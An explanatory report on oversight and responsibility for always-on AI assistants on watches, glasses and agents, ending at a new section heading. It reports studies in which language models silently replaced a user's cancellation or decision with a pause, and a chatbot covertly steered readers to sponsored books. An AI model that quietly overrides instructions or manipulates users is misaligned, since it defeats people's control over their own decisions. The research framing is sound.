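# Human oversight and responsibility for always-on AI assistants on personal devices

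## What an always-on assistant does, and the terms for control and responsibility

An always-on assistant is AI software that keeps running and taking in information between a person's requests. It runs on a device the person wears or carries, such as a watch, wristband, glasses or phone, or on a server linked to one. Earlier voice assistants waited for a command, answered it and stopped. Newer ones summarise conversations as they happen, point out a forgotten bill, or carry on with an errand after their owner has closed the app. People buy them to do this, but they are hard to oversee because much of the work happens while the person is attending to something else.

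The idea of an always-on assistant is older than the products. In the late 1980s Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began to describe "ubiquitous computing", in which many small computers would recede into the background of daily life. About a decade later the electronics firm Philips adopted the phrase "ambient intelligence" for rooms and objects that would detect people and respond to them. Both programmes largely lacked a general way to interpret ordinary speech and operate ordinary software, which large language models (AI models trained on vast amounts of text) have since supplied.

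### One day in five stages

Imagine a freelance journalist who wears a listening wristband and camera glasses. She has also given an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through other software) access to her email, calendar and files. The day that follows is invented, but by early December 2026 companies had begun selling or publicly testing each function in it, in one product or another.

A user switches on her assistant's wristband at eight. At breakfast a friend proposes meeting on Thursday and she agrees. The wristband transcribes the conversation, and a calendar invitation appears on her phone. On the way to work she looks at a flier for a concert and says the assistant's name. It finds tickets and asks before paying. In the afternoon, while reading her mail without being asked, the assistant finds that she never billed a magazine for an article. It prepares the invoice and asks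 whether to send it. In the evening it suggests a meatless menu for Saturday's dinner because she mentioned weeks ago that one of the guests is vegetarian.

Five kinds of work go into that day. Their names come from human psychology, and here they stand only for functions of the software.

Sensing is taking in information, whether through a microphone, a camera or a connection to an inbox. The agent found the missing invoice through the inbox, without using any sensor on the journalist's body.

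Inferring means interpreting the data an assistant collects, and much of it happens out of the wearer's sight. Siri Recap, an Apple Watch feature, takes notes on conversations through the day. According to Apple, the watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the iPhone, which transcribes and condenses it. A text less than half as long as the transcript then goes to Apple's servers, where a model writes the summary. The software also has to estimate which conversation the wearer belongs to, using signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are. Apple warns that the summaries may omit important details or get them wrong. Amazon's Bee wristband makes bolder inferences. According to Amazon, it identifies trends in how the wearer feels and changes in the wearer's relationships.

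Deciding means choosing what to do, if anything, about an inference. This step is easy to overlook because a decision to do nothing leaves little trace. If the agent finds an unpaid bill but ranks it too low to mention, the journalist never learns that the agent considered it.

An assistant acts when it changes something outside itself. Its intervention depth is how far it goes on its own. It can prepare material (a drafted invoice), suggest an action (the menu), or carry out the action (a sent email).

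Remembering is keeping information for later use. It makes the other four stages better informed, but it also preserves their mistakes. Muse, Meta's personal agent, can act on details that a person mentioned only once, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). This helps when the detail is correct, such as a guest being vegetarian, but the assistant could also act on something the wristband misheard.

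### Waiting for a request, or not

An assistant is proactive when it acts or offers help without an explicit request. An always-on assistant isn't necessarily proactive, as Apple's second listening feature shows. Live Rewind displays the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. Those words were spoken before the press, so the watch must already have been holding them in some form. Engadget's *Apple's latest watchOS 27 beta enables Siri Recap and Live Rewind* points out that the microphones can pick up sound constantly. Apple says the audio stays in an isolated part of the chip, which neither apps nor the company can reach, and that the chip deletes it after processing. Even with those protections, the watch picks up speech before the wearer asks for the text.

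By contrast, OpenAI's agents, which the company calls "dots", need no body-worn microphone and are thoroughly proactive. When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research, reading through the apps its user has connected. Its tools are read-only in this mode, so it cannot send messages, change what is in an app, or control the user's browser or computer, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A dot therefore senses, infers and remembers without being asked, but is blocked from acting during this research.

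It is better to judge oversight by the stages at which the assistant stops and waits for a person, because asking whether it is always on is too coarse.

### What was on sale in late 2026

Apple's two features arrived with the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 and had reached public beta by the end of the year, according to the set-up instructions in Tom's Guide's *Siri Recap is live for Apple Watch*. The wearer must switch each one on. Apple offers them only to adults, and at first only in English and outside the EU. Amazon was selling Bee Frontier, a wristband that also clips to clothing, for $74.99. A button starts and stops it, and a light shows when it is on.

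Meta sells its devices and its agent separately, which makes its position more complicated. The third-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a 12-megapixel camera, six microphones and a button that calls up Meta AI, Meta's older assistant. *Beyond phones* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a lighter audio model leaves out the camera, partly in answer to worries about covert recording. Wearers mostly have to call up Meta AI themselves, but Muse, the newer agent, changes that. Meta launched Muse as an app in September, and *The Biggest News From Connect 2026* (Meta, 2026) promised that glasses wearers would be able to say the agent's name and have it act on what they were looking at. *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Muse reached those watches in November, when it was open only to users in the US, Canada, Japan and Singapore. On 3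 December Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device with two cameras. By then Muse was in beta on the glasses, according to CNA's *Meta starts selling $299 Muse Charm AI device*.

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained* lists several rivals, including SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot, so the products discussed here are only some of those available.

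| Product | What it takes in | How far it goes without asking | What it keeps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Rewind (Apple Watch) | The last 15 seconds of speech | Shows a text snippet | Nothing, unless the wearer saves the snippet or puts a question to Siri about it | Apple |
| Siri Recap (Apple Watch) | Conversations, at times or places the wearer sets | Writes a summary | Summaries; the wearer can have them delete themselves within 7 days | Apple |
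| Bee (Amazon) | Conversations after a button press; connected mail, calendar, health data | Summarises, recommends goals, drafts emails, creates invitations | Transcripts and summaries, which the wearer can delete | Amazon |
| Muse (Meta) | Connected accounts; on glasses, what the wearer is looking at | Suggests unprompted and does tasks Meta rates as low-risk | Details about the person, until told to forget them | Meta |
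| Dots (OpenAI) | Connected apps and files | Whatever OpenAI's built-in rules and the user's own rules allow | Context that follows the user from ChatGPT to Slack | The Indian Express |

These entries rest largely on what the companies have published, which is good evidence of how a product should behave but much weaker evidence of how it does. Some of the wording is also vague about when the user must approve an action. Amazon writes that when a wearer mentions needing to send an email, Bee can draft it and "handle it for you", which leaves unclear whether Bee sends the email before the wearer has read it. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something, but completes "low-risk" tasks without approval. Meta decides which tasks count as low-risk. The same article quotes Meta as saying that Muse "can and will still make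 mistakes".

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through ordinary chat apps. It became popular early in 2026, before the large companies had comparable products. Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta's agent to be more accessible than platforms like OpenClaw. OpenClaw does not fit the table because it can cover any of the five stages, depending on what its owner connects and permits. No company sets limits on how the owner uses it.

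### Oversight, and the two ways of exercising it

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice what an AI system is doing, understand it, and change or stop it in time. Any one of these can fail while the others work. The light on a wristband shows the journalist that it is listening but not what it has inferred. If she reads a log of the agent's activity on Sunday, she may fully understand an email it sent on Friday, but it is too late to stop it. Muse's log also covers planned actions, which helps her step in on time if she opens it before they happen.

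A person can oversee an assistant by approving each act or by supervising. In the first case, which engineers often call "human in the loop", the assistant sends an approval request, which asks the person to accept or reject a step, and does nothing until it gets an answer. In the second, often called "human on the loop", the assistant acts without waiting for approval, and the person can watch and intervene.

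Approval and supervision differ in practice when the person doesn't respond. If the journalist is asleep or driving, an unanswered approval request blocks the act, whereas under supervision the act goes ahead. Approval therefore protects her when she is absent but requires her attention when she is present. Supervision requires less of her attention but protects her only as far as she monitors the assistant. A veto window is a form of supervision with a deadline, in which the assistant announces an act and carries it out after a short period unless the person cancels.

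A single product usually mixes approval and supervision. Users of OpenAI's Dots can write Custom Rules that sort an agent's possible actions into those it performs independently, those that need manual approval and those it may never perform, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Putting an action in the first group gives standing permission, meaning the user consents once to many later actions. The user then supervises those actions instead of approving each one, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Users can also open the agent's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, but nothing requires them to.

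### Who makes the choice

Approving and supervising are ways of checking an act. Decisions also differ in who makes them. In a human-led decision, the person chooses with the AI's help. For example, the journalist asks for vegetarian restaurants near the office, gets four, and picks one. In a collaborative decision, the two shape the choice together. The agent proposes a week of dinners, she removes the lentils and adds a budget, and the agent rearranges the rest, so the final plan is not quite what either started with. In an AI-led decision, the AI chooses and the person can at most object, as when the agent moves a dental appointment that clashes with a deadline and then tells her.

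These labels fit single decisions better than whole products, since the same agent may make all three kinds of decision in one morning. They also indicate little about who does the work. If an agent buys the exact train ticket its user selected, the decision is human-led even though the agent carried it out without help.

The unsent invoice is a harder case, taken from a real example OpenAI gives of what a dot can do. A tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, and the tester's dot prepared the invoice and sent it after getting approval. If the tester checked the amount and could have reworded the text, the decision was collaborative. If the tester read only the first line and tapped "yes", the AI led the decision and the tester merely didn't object. The record might look identical in both cases.

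### The parties, and two kinds of answering for the result

The wearer is the person who uses the device, even if they only carry it in a pocket. A bystander is anyone else within range of its sensors. The friend at breakfast is a bystander, and chose none of the settings that govern what the wristband does with the conversation. Siri Recap, for instance, does not label speakers, but a name spoken in the conversation may appear in the summary.

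The provider supplies the assistant and decides how it behaves by default, and the device maker builds the hardware. Apple is both when Siri Recap runs on an Apple Watch. When Muse runs on the same watch, Apple makes the microphones and Meta decides what the agent does with a spoken request. With OpenClaw, much of the provider's role falls to the owner, who chooses the permissions, the machine and usually the underlying AI model.

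The last group is the merchants and other services the assistant deals with, such as shops, booking sites and payment firms. Muse can pay through Link, a payment service built by Stripe, and Link's protections cover lost or damaged items and some returns. Someone who negotiates with another person's assistant over a used car is in much the same position as a merchant.

Suppose the agent buys the journalist a concert ticket for the wrong night. Someone is morally responsible for the purchase if they deserve blame for the mistake, or would have deserved praise had it gone well. Someone is liable if they have a legal duty to bear or compensate the loss. One can apply without the other. A seller may have to refund the ticket though it did nothing wrong, and many legal systems make manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods without proof of carelessness. Conversely, a wearer who leaves the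 wristband running while a friend talks about an illness may deserve blame even if the friend has no legal claim.

Blame generally depends on what people knew and could have prevented, so a wearer who had no real chance to notice the wrong date is hard to blame, and attention shifts to whoever left her without that chance. A court or legislature, however, can make a party bear the loss even if that party also had no real chance to notice the error, for example because it can insure against the loss.

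## How an always-on assistant changes a person's control

Someone who types a request into ordinary software has several checks on it without trying. She decides what she wants, the software does nothing until she presses a key, and she is looking at the screen when the answer arrives. An always-on assistant removes some of these checks and weakens the rest. This is easiest to see in a prototype whose makers wore it themselves and logged every request.

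### VisionClaw, glasses that see and act

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. Smart glasses that answer questions about what the wearer sees had mostly been separate from AI agents, which could operate software but could not see the wearer's surroundings. The glasses stream sound and about one camera frame per second through a phone app to Gemini Live, a Google model that processes both and replies aloud. When a request requires action, Gemini writes a short description of the task and passes it to OpenClaw, which runs on a separate computer. OpenClaw does the task in a browser, inbox or notes app and sends back the result, which Gemini reads out. For example, a wearer can hold up a product, ask about its price and reviews, and have VisionClaw put it in an Amazon cart if they look good.

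VisionClaw senses continuously but acts only after a spoken request. The wearer speaks to one model, which rewords her request for another, and she doesn't hear the rewording.

Four of the researchers wore the glasses in daily life from February through March 2026, for an average of 13.8 active days each. They made 555 requests, or 10.1 per active day, in 25.8 hours of use. Each request led to an average of 3.2 tool executions (single operations by the agent, such as running a command or searching the web). About 30% of requests were to look something up, and 19% were for shopping. The researchers also used the glasses to save receipts and posters, handle email while brushing their teeth, ask what they had eaten that week, and switch off the lights from bed.

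A team that wears its own prototype can log private data that it could hardly ask strangers for, and can observe habits that appear only after weeks of use. But the experience of four builders cannot show how often other people would have the same problems. They knew how the system worked, set up their own copies of OpenClaw, and had a stake in the result, so the study is most convincing where they report trouble with their own system. They found the wearer's privacy less of a worry than they had expected, but we can learn little from this about wearers whose data sits on a company's server. The study had no comparison group, and no one interviewed the bystanders.

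### What happens to the ordinary checks

When the journalist asks an assistant to bill the magazine, she has defined the job and has it in mind. If the agent finds the unbilled article by itself, it brings her a half-done job, perhaps while she is cooking, and she has to work out whether she wants it done at all. The agent has also had to guess what she would want, which can be hard even for a person. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), a researcher posing as an AI watched the screens of 14 people as they explored a public database, listened to them think aloud, and sent help whenever it seemed useful. The participants took up 38 of the 70 unrequested messages. The others often came at the wrong moment or weren't welcome.

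When an assistant acts without being asked, people have to control it in advance, through settings. Khan and colleagues later built a working assistant, SpotMe, which follows a user's screen, speech and clicks and decides whether to stay silent, ask if help is wanted, or help directly. In a study with 16 people, participants could leave all its inputs on and still limit it to asking or to staying silent. They could also open a list of moments when SpotMe had considered helping but stayed silent. Without the list, they could not have disagreed with those decisions, because nothing appears on the screen when SpotMe stays silent.

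An always-on assistant also collects information before anyone knows what it is for. One VisionClaw wearer had not planned to record a casual conversation, realised midway that it was valuable, and said "save this conversation to memory". The system could save it because it had been capturing the audio all along. Another wearer asked about a printed paper that had already moved out of the camera's view, and VisionClaw answered from earlier frames. Both wearers got what they wanted, but they chose the purpose after the information was collected, so the other person in the conversation could not have agreed to that purpose when speaking. The wearer also loses some control, because the microphone captures facts that a person typing a question could choose to leave out.

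People may also start to adapt to the sensors. After Khan and colleagues showed participants which signals SpotMe used, some changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that the software could read them better. The sessions were staged and short, so it is unknown whether anyone would keep this up for months.

The number of operations can also make an always-on assistant hard to supervise. At VisionClaw's averages, a wearer's 10 daily requests produce about 32 operations. On the busiest day one wearer made 69 requests, which would produce about 220 operations at the same rate. Many operations are harmless, such as reading a file or loading a page, but a person can't know which ones without looking. Asking the person to approve more of them can weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer only five requests with one that sends hundreds. Under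 the second guard, the reviewer is clicking from habit by the three-hundredth routine approval and lets a dangerous request through, even though that guard seems safer. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Part of the difficulty, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that the same person must pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at once.

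*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes usage data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They still oversee their agents, stepping in when something looks wrong instead of checking every step. This works only if they can see something going wrong, which is easier at a desk than on a walk.

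An assistant is even harder to oversee on glasses without a display. VisionClaw, which runs on such glasses, took a median of 12.2 seconds to respond. Wearers found this wait less stressful than staring at a loading icon because they could carry on walking or cooking, but they often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed. One compared issuing a command to a "lottery" because nothing indicated beforehand what the system could do. Wearers didn't trust it to email important contacts or buy things unless they could check on a screen, so they went back to their phones for those tasks.

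Memory changes control more slowly. In the first days, VisionClaw's wearers asked for weather, news and products. Weeks later they got briefings that drew on their calendar, email and lab notes, and one had imported years of Google, Facebook and ChatGPT records. Each addition made the assistant more useful and harder to give up. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes two reasons switching is hard. A person has to teach a new assistant her preferences, and if she has told the old one intimate things, giving it up is also a psychological loss. The paper proposes that a right to move one's history to another provider would make switching easier, but it argues this from theory, without measuring it. The difficulty of switching matters for oversight because quitting is the one check that works even when a person doesn't understand how the assistant operates.

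Accumulated history can also interfere with a new instruction. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six language models help a company founder think through taking the firm public. After ten turns, the founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision. In 45, the model did not provide the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or a delay. Each history was a single conversation, so the test does not show whether months of stored memory would make a model more or less likely to hold on to a person's earlier direction.

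### Feeling in control and being able to check

Liu and colleagues also ran a laboratory test in which 12 people each used VisionClaw, OpenClaw on a phone, and glasses running Gemini alone. OpenClaw could act but not see, so participants had to describe what was in front of them. With the Gemini glasses, they could ask about what they saw but had to finish each task by hand on a phone. The tasks were to save the details of a printed receipt, draft an email to the first author of a printed paper, look up a book and add it to a cart if its rating was above 4.5, and operate a smart bulb.

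| Measure | VisionClaw (sees and acts) | Phone agent (acts only) | Glasses with Gemini (see only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 86 seconds | 98 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Tasks done correctly | 85.4% | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Receipt notes done correctly | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| "I felt in control of the system's actions" (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| Confidence that the task was done correctly (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.00 | 5.08 |

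Tasks took 13% less time with VisionClaw than with the phone agent and 37% less than with the glasses that could not act. The 13% is weak evidence because the difference was not statistically significant on any single task. VisionClaw was significantly faster than the glasses that could not act on the email and bulb tasks. The differences in success were not significant, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real drop. Participants failed 7 of 48 tasks with VisionClaw and 1 of 48 with the glasses that could not act. Five of the seven failures were on receipt tasks, mostly because the camera did not capture small print well.

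Participants reported more control with VisionClaw than with glasses that could not act, though that difference wasn't significant on its own. They felt most in control with the phone agent. More worryingly, they were about equally confident in all three set-ups that the tasks had come out right, although five of the 12 receipt notes made with VisionClaw were wrong. Each rating covered all four tasks, so it can't be matched to a particular note, but the average gives no sign that people noticed the errors.

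People can feel more in control of an assistant even as its work gets harder to check. They seem to feel in control when they easily get the result they want, but to check that result they need to see how the assistant produced it. Participants whose glasses could not act had to put the receipt note together themselves. One complained of having to "do things manually in the end", but participants read the note while doing that work.

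Yang's experiment with 360 people shows that an assistant can override a person's decision without the person noticing. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and, with an AI assistant, wrote a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor withdrew most of their money, the participants decided to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and 45 sent it. Another 60 got the letter they had asked for, and 53 sent it. The participants who received the altered letter rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision or change their mind than the other group did, and they were about as confident in the decision. When the assistant argued openly instead, people noticed, and fewer than two-thirds sent any letter,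 but every letter they sent carried out their instruction.

The setting probably exaggerates the effect. The money was imaginary, and 43% of those who got the correct letter later said they would rather suspend too, so the original decision was not firm for many participants. Participants also couldn't edit the letter. Still, 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, although they had sent a letter that did not do so, with its whole text on their screens. Someone who only heard a spoken "done, I've sent it" would have had less information.

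Part of the explanation may lie in what people feel responsible for. People tend to perceive a deliberate act and its effect as closer together in time than they were, and psychologists use this error to measure the feeling of having caused something. Some think it reflects perceived cause and effect more than control. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had 50 people press a key, after which a synthetic voice said "left" or "right" and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. By this measure, participants felt they had caused the voice's reply but not the movement that followed. When asked afterwards, they judged that they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction. If they had pressed the space bar and got a random direction, they mostly judged that they had not.

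Pressing an arrow key is very different from instructing an agent, but the pattern suggests a risk for voice assistants. A quick spoken reply could make people feel in control whatever happens next. With a vague instruction such as "sort out my inbox", as with the space bar, the person may not feel responsible for the result. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers should get people to stop and reflect on their instructions and shouldn't rely on intuition. Khan and colleagues add that, in earlier research, even controls with no effect on a system could make people feel more in control of it. A survey in which wearers say they feel in control is therefore poor evidence that they would catch a mistake.

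### The case that wearable AI enlarges agency

Agency here means a person's capacity to carry out her own purposes. The best argument for wearable assistants is that many people have purposes they can't carry out because their hands are full, they forget, or they can't see a screen. The World Economic Forum's *How could wearable AI augment daily life and connection?* describes how glasses could show a wearer where she last left her keys or translate between a traveller and a French shopkeeper. Its strongest example is already available on Meta's glasses. Wearers with impaired vision can use a voice command to reach a volunteer from the service Be My Eyes, who describes what is in front of them. The wearer decides when to call and what to ask, and she no longer has to navigate a phone's menus. The article offers no measurements, and it quotes Mark Zuckerberg, whose company sells the glasses,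 on the "greater agency" that AI will bring.

In the interviews behind *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people most often described a stronger sense of agency after working conversational AI into their lives. One woman said colleagues had told her that she spoke differently and thought more broadly. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people tried an assistant on smart glasses that proactively guides the wearer through a task step by step, and 90% found it useful, though a few who already knew the task wanted shorter instructions. Their ratings don't measure whether the help left them more capable.

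The Oura ring records its wearers' sleep and gives them advice, but does not act for them. In *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025) draw on their earlier studies of long-term users. After a year of steady use, the users said the ring had helped their sleep and habits, but their sleep data showed no improvement. In interviews, some said that it told them nothing new or contradicted how they felt, and some had come to think that work or school kept them from changing anything. Nolasco and colleagues argue that when a device both collects the data and draws the conclusions, wearers get no practice at reflecting and lose touch with their own experience. They propose that people record and interpret part of the data themselves.

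The paper is a position piece that rests on small studies, and the lack of improvement in the sleep record has other possible explanations. Users may have slept badly because of their jobs, as they said, or may have improved in ways the ring did not detect. In a more favorable trial, *HiMe* (2026), nine people used a health agent linked to their wearables for two months and said its unprompted sleep and recovery reports brought them back to data they had been ignoring. They rated its proactive side 4.56 out of 5. But these are the users' own impressions, the kind of evidence that the Oura data contradicted. Both findings can be true, since a report can draw people's attention to their sleep without improving it.

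Unrequested help can also put people off. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked working adults, 761 in one experiment and 571 in another, to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Those who imagined unrequested help from an AI felt their competence more threatened than those who imagined asking for it, and they were less willing to accept the help. Whether the AI offered help or simply went ahead made no significant difference. Imagined reactions to a pop-up may be harsher than real ones, and a work presentation touches people's pride more than a shopping list does. Still, a polite offer may not restore the control people have when they ask for help. People can also regret help they rate as successful, as Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found in *Assistant or Actor?* when they watched students use an agent that acted without showing them first.

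### The case that it can steer thought

Rosenberg (2026), who helped pioneer virtual and augmented reality, argues that wearable AI is more like a prosthesis for the mind than a tool. A tool amplifies a person's effort and leaves her in charge, as a bicycle does, and Steve Jobs called the personal computer a "bicycle of the mind". A wearable assistant also takes in her reactions and says things that change what she thinks next, so it can use each reaction to adjust its influence. If a company gave the assistant the goal of selling running shoes, the assistant could make one remark, detect the wearer's hesitation, and try another. In VentureBeat, Rosenberg adds that the wearer might not notice the switch from helping to selling, because the same voice has been giving her good advice all day.

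This argument assumes that a company gives the assistant a goal other than the wearer's, that adaptive conversation is persuasive, and that people fail to notice the persuasion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the last two assumptions with 2,012 regular readers, who each picked an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, close to chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, which was not significantly more. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% chose one. When they told it to persuade without being noticed, only 40.7% did, but hardly anyone could identify the promoted books.

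Persuasion worked and mostly went unnoticed, as Rosenberg expects. But conversation alone did little, and most of the effect came from an instruction that users couldn't see, so responsibility lies more with whoever writes the instructions than with the technology. The harm was modest. When offered $1 in place of the book, only 30% to 39% of people in each group kept the book, and those who had been persuaded kept it about as often as the others. Most of those who kept it did so again after learning how they had been persuaded. The experiment was a single session at a screen, without sensors. A wearable would know far more about its owner and have months to learn what persuades her, although she would also have that time to learn its habits.

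Rosenberg wants assistants to announce when they speak for a sponsor, but the evidence for that remedy is discouraging. In the same book experiment, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored title after being warned and seeing those titles labelled, which was not a statistically significant drop. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Rosenberg's stricter proposal looks better. He would forbid assistants to use a persuasive loop to steer a person towards anything she hasn't asked for help with, and would allow other such loops only in medicine, health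 and education, with her consent.

An assistant can influence its owner even if no sponsor is involved. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophers' puzzle about prediction. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted whether they would take one box or two, and had put $3 in the second box only if it predicted they would take that box alone. By the time they chose, the money was either there or not, though the prediction itself could still change their choice. The stakes were tiny and the puzzle is artificial. But an assistant that prepares Saturday's menu before its owner has thought about dinner is also making a prediction about her, and she may go along with the prediction for the same reason.

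Who programs or operates an assistant seems to matter to people more than how much it does on its own. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots and found that a third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot lowered their sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. The sample was small and mostly young women, few of whom had lived with a robot. If the result holds for wearables, people would object most to third-party influence, the kind that readers in the book experiment were worst at detecting.

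## Setting when the device may listen and look

The first decision about an always-on assistant is when its microphones and cameras may capture anything, because every later check applies only to information the device already has. A device can listen and look while its owner wears it for one task, when she presses a button, at times and places she has chosen, or continuously.

| Setting | Who can tell it is on | What it keeps | What the wearer loses |
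|---|---|---|---|
| Worn for one task | The wearer, and anyone who recognises the device | Material from that task | Help with whatever comes up between tasks |
| Button press | The wearer, and others if they notice a light or sound | The item she captured | Anything she didn't think to capture in time |
| Set times or places | The wearer, if the device notifies her; other people mostly can't | Notes on everything in that period | Conversations outside the schedule |
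| Continuous | The wearer knows in general; others see nothing change | Anything from nothing to a full history, as the provider decides | No help, but she never gets a moment when she knows it is off |

### Putting a device on for one task

Tussa and Heredia (2026) tried the narrowest setting in *The Pen*, using a prototype that looks like a pen and sits behind the ear. It has a microphone, a camera, a speaker and a small motor that vibrates to show its state. One press takes a photo, and holding the press lets the wearer ask a question aloud. The device processes sound and images locally. The wearer puts it on when a task begins and takes it off when the task ends.

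Six first-time users tried a wearable device for 12 to 30 minutes at a time, while studying or brainstorming at a whiteboard. The researchers told them beforehand that putting the device on started a session and taking it off ended one. Taking it off felt final, as intended, but putting it on did not reliably feel like a start, and one participant said the session seemed active only after a press. Removal is therefore a good "off" signal, but people need a vibration or sound to know that a device is on. Watches and glasses can't easily use removal as an off signal, because people keep wearing them to tell the time or to see.

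Participants felt more in control, and several liked using the device only at chosen moments. But they had to retake some photos, which interrupted their work, and some wanted the device to offer more help unprompted. They were uncomfortable using it around others, mainly because people could hear them and might object to the camera. Short sessions with six people can show where a design confuses its users, but not how often. Tussa and Heredia did not study the people nearby, who have little reason to suspect that a pen behind someone's ear contains a camera.

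### Pressing a button after the words

Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech, so it has to listen before the wearer presses the button. Apple says the feature does not transcribe in the background, and that the text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims. The watch and iPhone do all the processing unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it, which sends the text to Apple's cloud.

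When the wearer presses to capture what was just said, the watch plays a chime, even if it is on silent or she has headphones connected, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol. This is a stronger signal than most devices give, but it comes after the watch has already heard the previous 15 seconds of speech. A friend who hears the chime can only stop talking or ask her not to save the text.

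The short window protects the friend but makes the device somewhat less useful to the wearer. If she realises a minute later that a remark mattered, the device no longer has the recording. The VisionClaw wearer who decided halfway through a conversation to save it would have lost most of it under this setting.

### Listening on a schedule

The wearer can limit Siri Recap's note-taking to certain hours or locations, such as "only at work" or "never at night", and can switch it on or off by hand at any time. The watch notifies her when a schedule starts or stops it. But Tom's Guide shows that she can skip the schedule during set-up by tapping "Not now". If she then leaves the feature on, it listens almost continuously, pausing when she plays audio through headphones, takes a call on them or turns on noise cancellation.

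Whoever oversees the device should check the setting that automatically deletes summaries. The wearer can also export a summary to another app, where Apple's deletion timer presumably no longer applies.

Apple lists the chime and the display signal only for Live Rewind, which shows 15 seconds of speech. For Siri Recap, which can run all day, it asks wearers to be considerate where conversations might be private. So people nearby get no comparable warning when Siri Recap is running.

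Location rules usually protect other people better than time rules, because clinics and schools are sensitive at any hour. But the wearer picks the locations for her own convenience, and "only at work" may suit her while being the worst choice for her colleagues. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that using smart glasses at work raises concerns about monitoring employees and exposing confidential information.

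### Listening all the time

Some kinds of help require continuous sensing. Sound Recognition on the same watch listens for sirens, alarms and doorbells and alerts a wearer who is deaf or hard of hearing. If she had to press a button to start it, she would already need to know about the siren. The feature can work without storing conversations. Apple's music detector is similarly limited and sends the song-recognition service Shazam an acoustic signature that no one can turn back into the original sound.

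VisionClaw's stream of sound and images was also continuous, but it gave out more information than a doorbell detector does. A sensible starting point is to let narrow detectors run all the time, allow note-taking only after a press or on a short schedule, and turn on the camera only for a request. The wearer would lose some of the unplanned captures that VisionClaw's testers valued, but she could widen the settings if she missed them.

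### On the device or in the cloud

A device that processes sound itself keeps the raw audio away from the provider's staff and anyone who breaks into the provider's servers. Cloud processing allows larger models, but the wearer has to trust the provider's account of what happens to the data. Siri Recap combines the two approaches by sending a condensed text to Apple's cloud. Apple says the cloud stores nothing and that independent experts can verify this.

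Local processing also has weaknesses. *Smart glasses* (2026), a collection of positions from the G7 data protection authorities, points out that glasses are exposed to malware, loss and theft, and that their small batteries and processors can limit strong encryption. Local processing also doesn't restrict what the wearer does with the information. If Siri Recap summarises a friend's account of an illness, only the wearer can open the summary, but she can forward it to anyone.

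Cloud processing can let people the wearer never thought about see what the device records. Workers in Kenya who reviewed images from Meta's glasses told two Swedish newspapers that software sometimes failed to blur faces, according to the L.A. Times' *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users’ consent, lawsuit claims* (2026). Meta replied that, like many companies, it may review data from people who use its AI, and that it filters the data to remove identifying information.

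Either arrangement is hard for an outsider to check. The trade site PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) recounts how the city's privacy regulator took apart a first-generation pair and monitored the app's traffic. Investigators could not read the storage chip, and the encryption that protects the wearer from eavesdroppers hid most of the traffic from them too. They did learn that deleting a chat with Meta AI left the same question in a separate voice log, and that withdrawing consent to voice storage did not remove older recordings. A wearer can do a simpler version of this test by deleting a conversation and then requesting a copy of her data.

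### Lights and sounds

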